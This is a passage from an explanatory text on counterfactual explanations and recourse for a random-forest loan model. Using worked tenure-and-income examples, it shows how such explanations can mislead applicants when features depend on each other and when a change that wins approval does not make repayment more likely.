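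Both sentences describe what the forest would have predicted for different values, but an applicant may read them as a promise about what will happen if they act. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020), in a survey of recourse research, quote definitions that differ on this point. One refers to changes a person can undertake to improve their outcome, and another to obtaining the desired outcome "from a fixed model", which is all that a counterfactual by itself covers.

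Actions usually change more than one feature. Upadhyay and colleagues report the objection that recommended changes are often based on the false assumption that features are independent. Suppose the applicant's pay rises by 4,000 for each year they stay. After five more years, they would have a tenure of seven years and an income of 50,000, and the forest would approve them. The answer "seven more years in the job" keeps income at 30,000, so it overstates the wait by two years.

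The opposite error is also possible. A tenure of 7 with an income of 46 is enough for approval, but if the applicant reaches a tenure of 7 and then moves to a job that pays 46, their tenure falls to zero. Only Tree 2 then votes for approval, and the forest rejects them. To predict this, the lender would need to know how changing one feature affects another, but the forest contains only the patterns that helped it predict repayment.

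P2 is a real borrower, so the values in P2's record fit together, but the record does not show how P2 reached that income or what would happen if the applicant tried to do the same.

A change that gets an applicant approved may also leave them no more likely to repay. People with a long tenure may repay more often because a stable life helps them keep both their job and their payment schedule. If so, staying in a job only to get approved may not improve the applicant's chance of repaying. Even if P2 repaid, that would not show how the applicant would manage the same loan on the same income.
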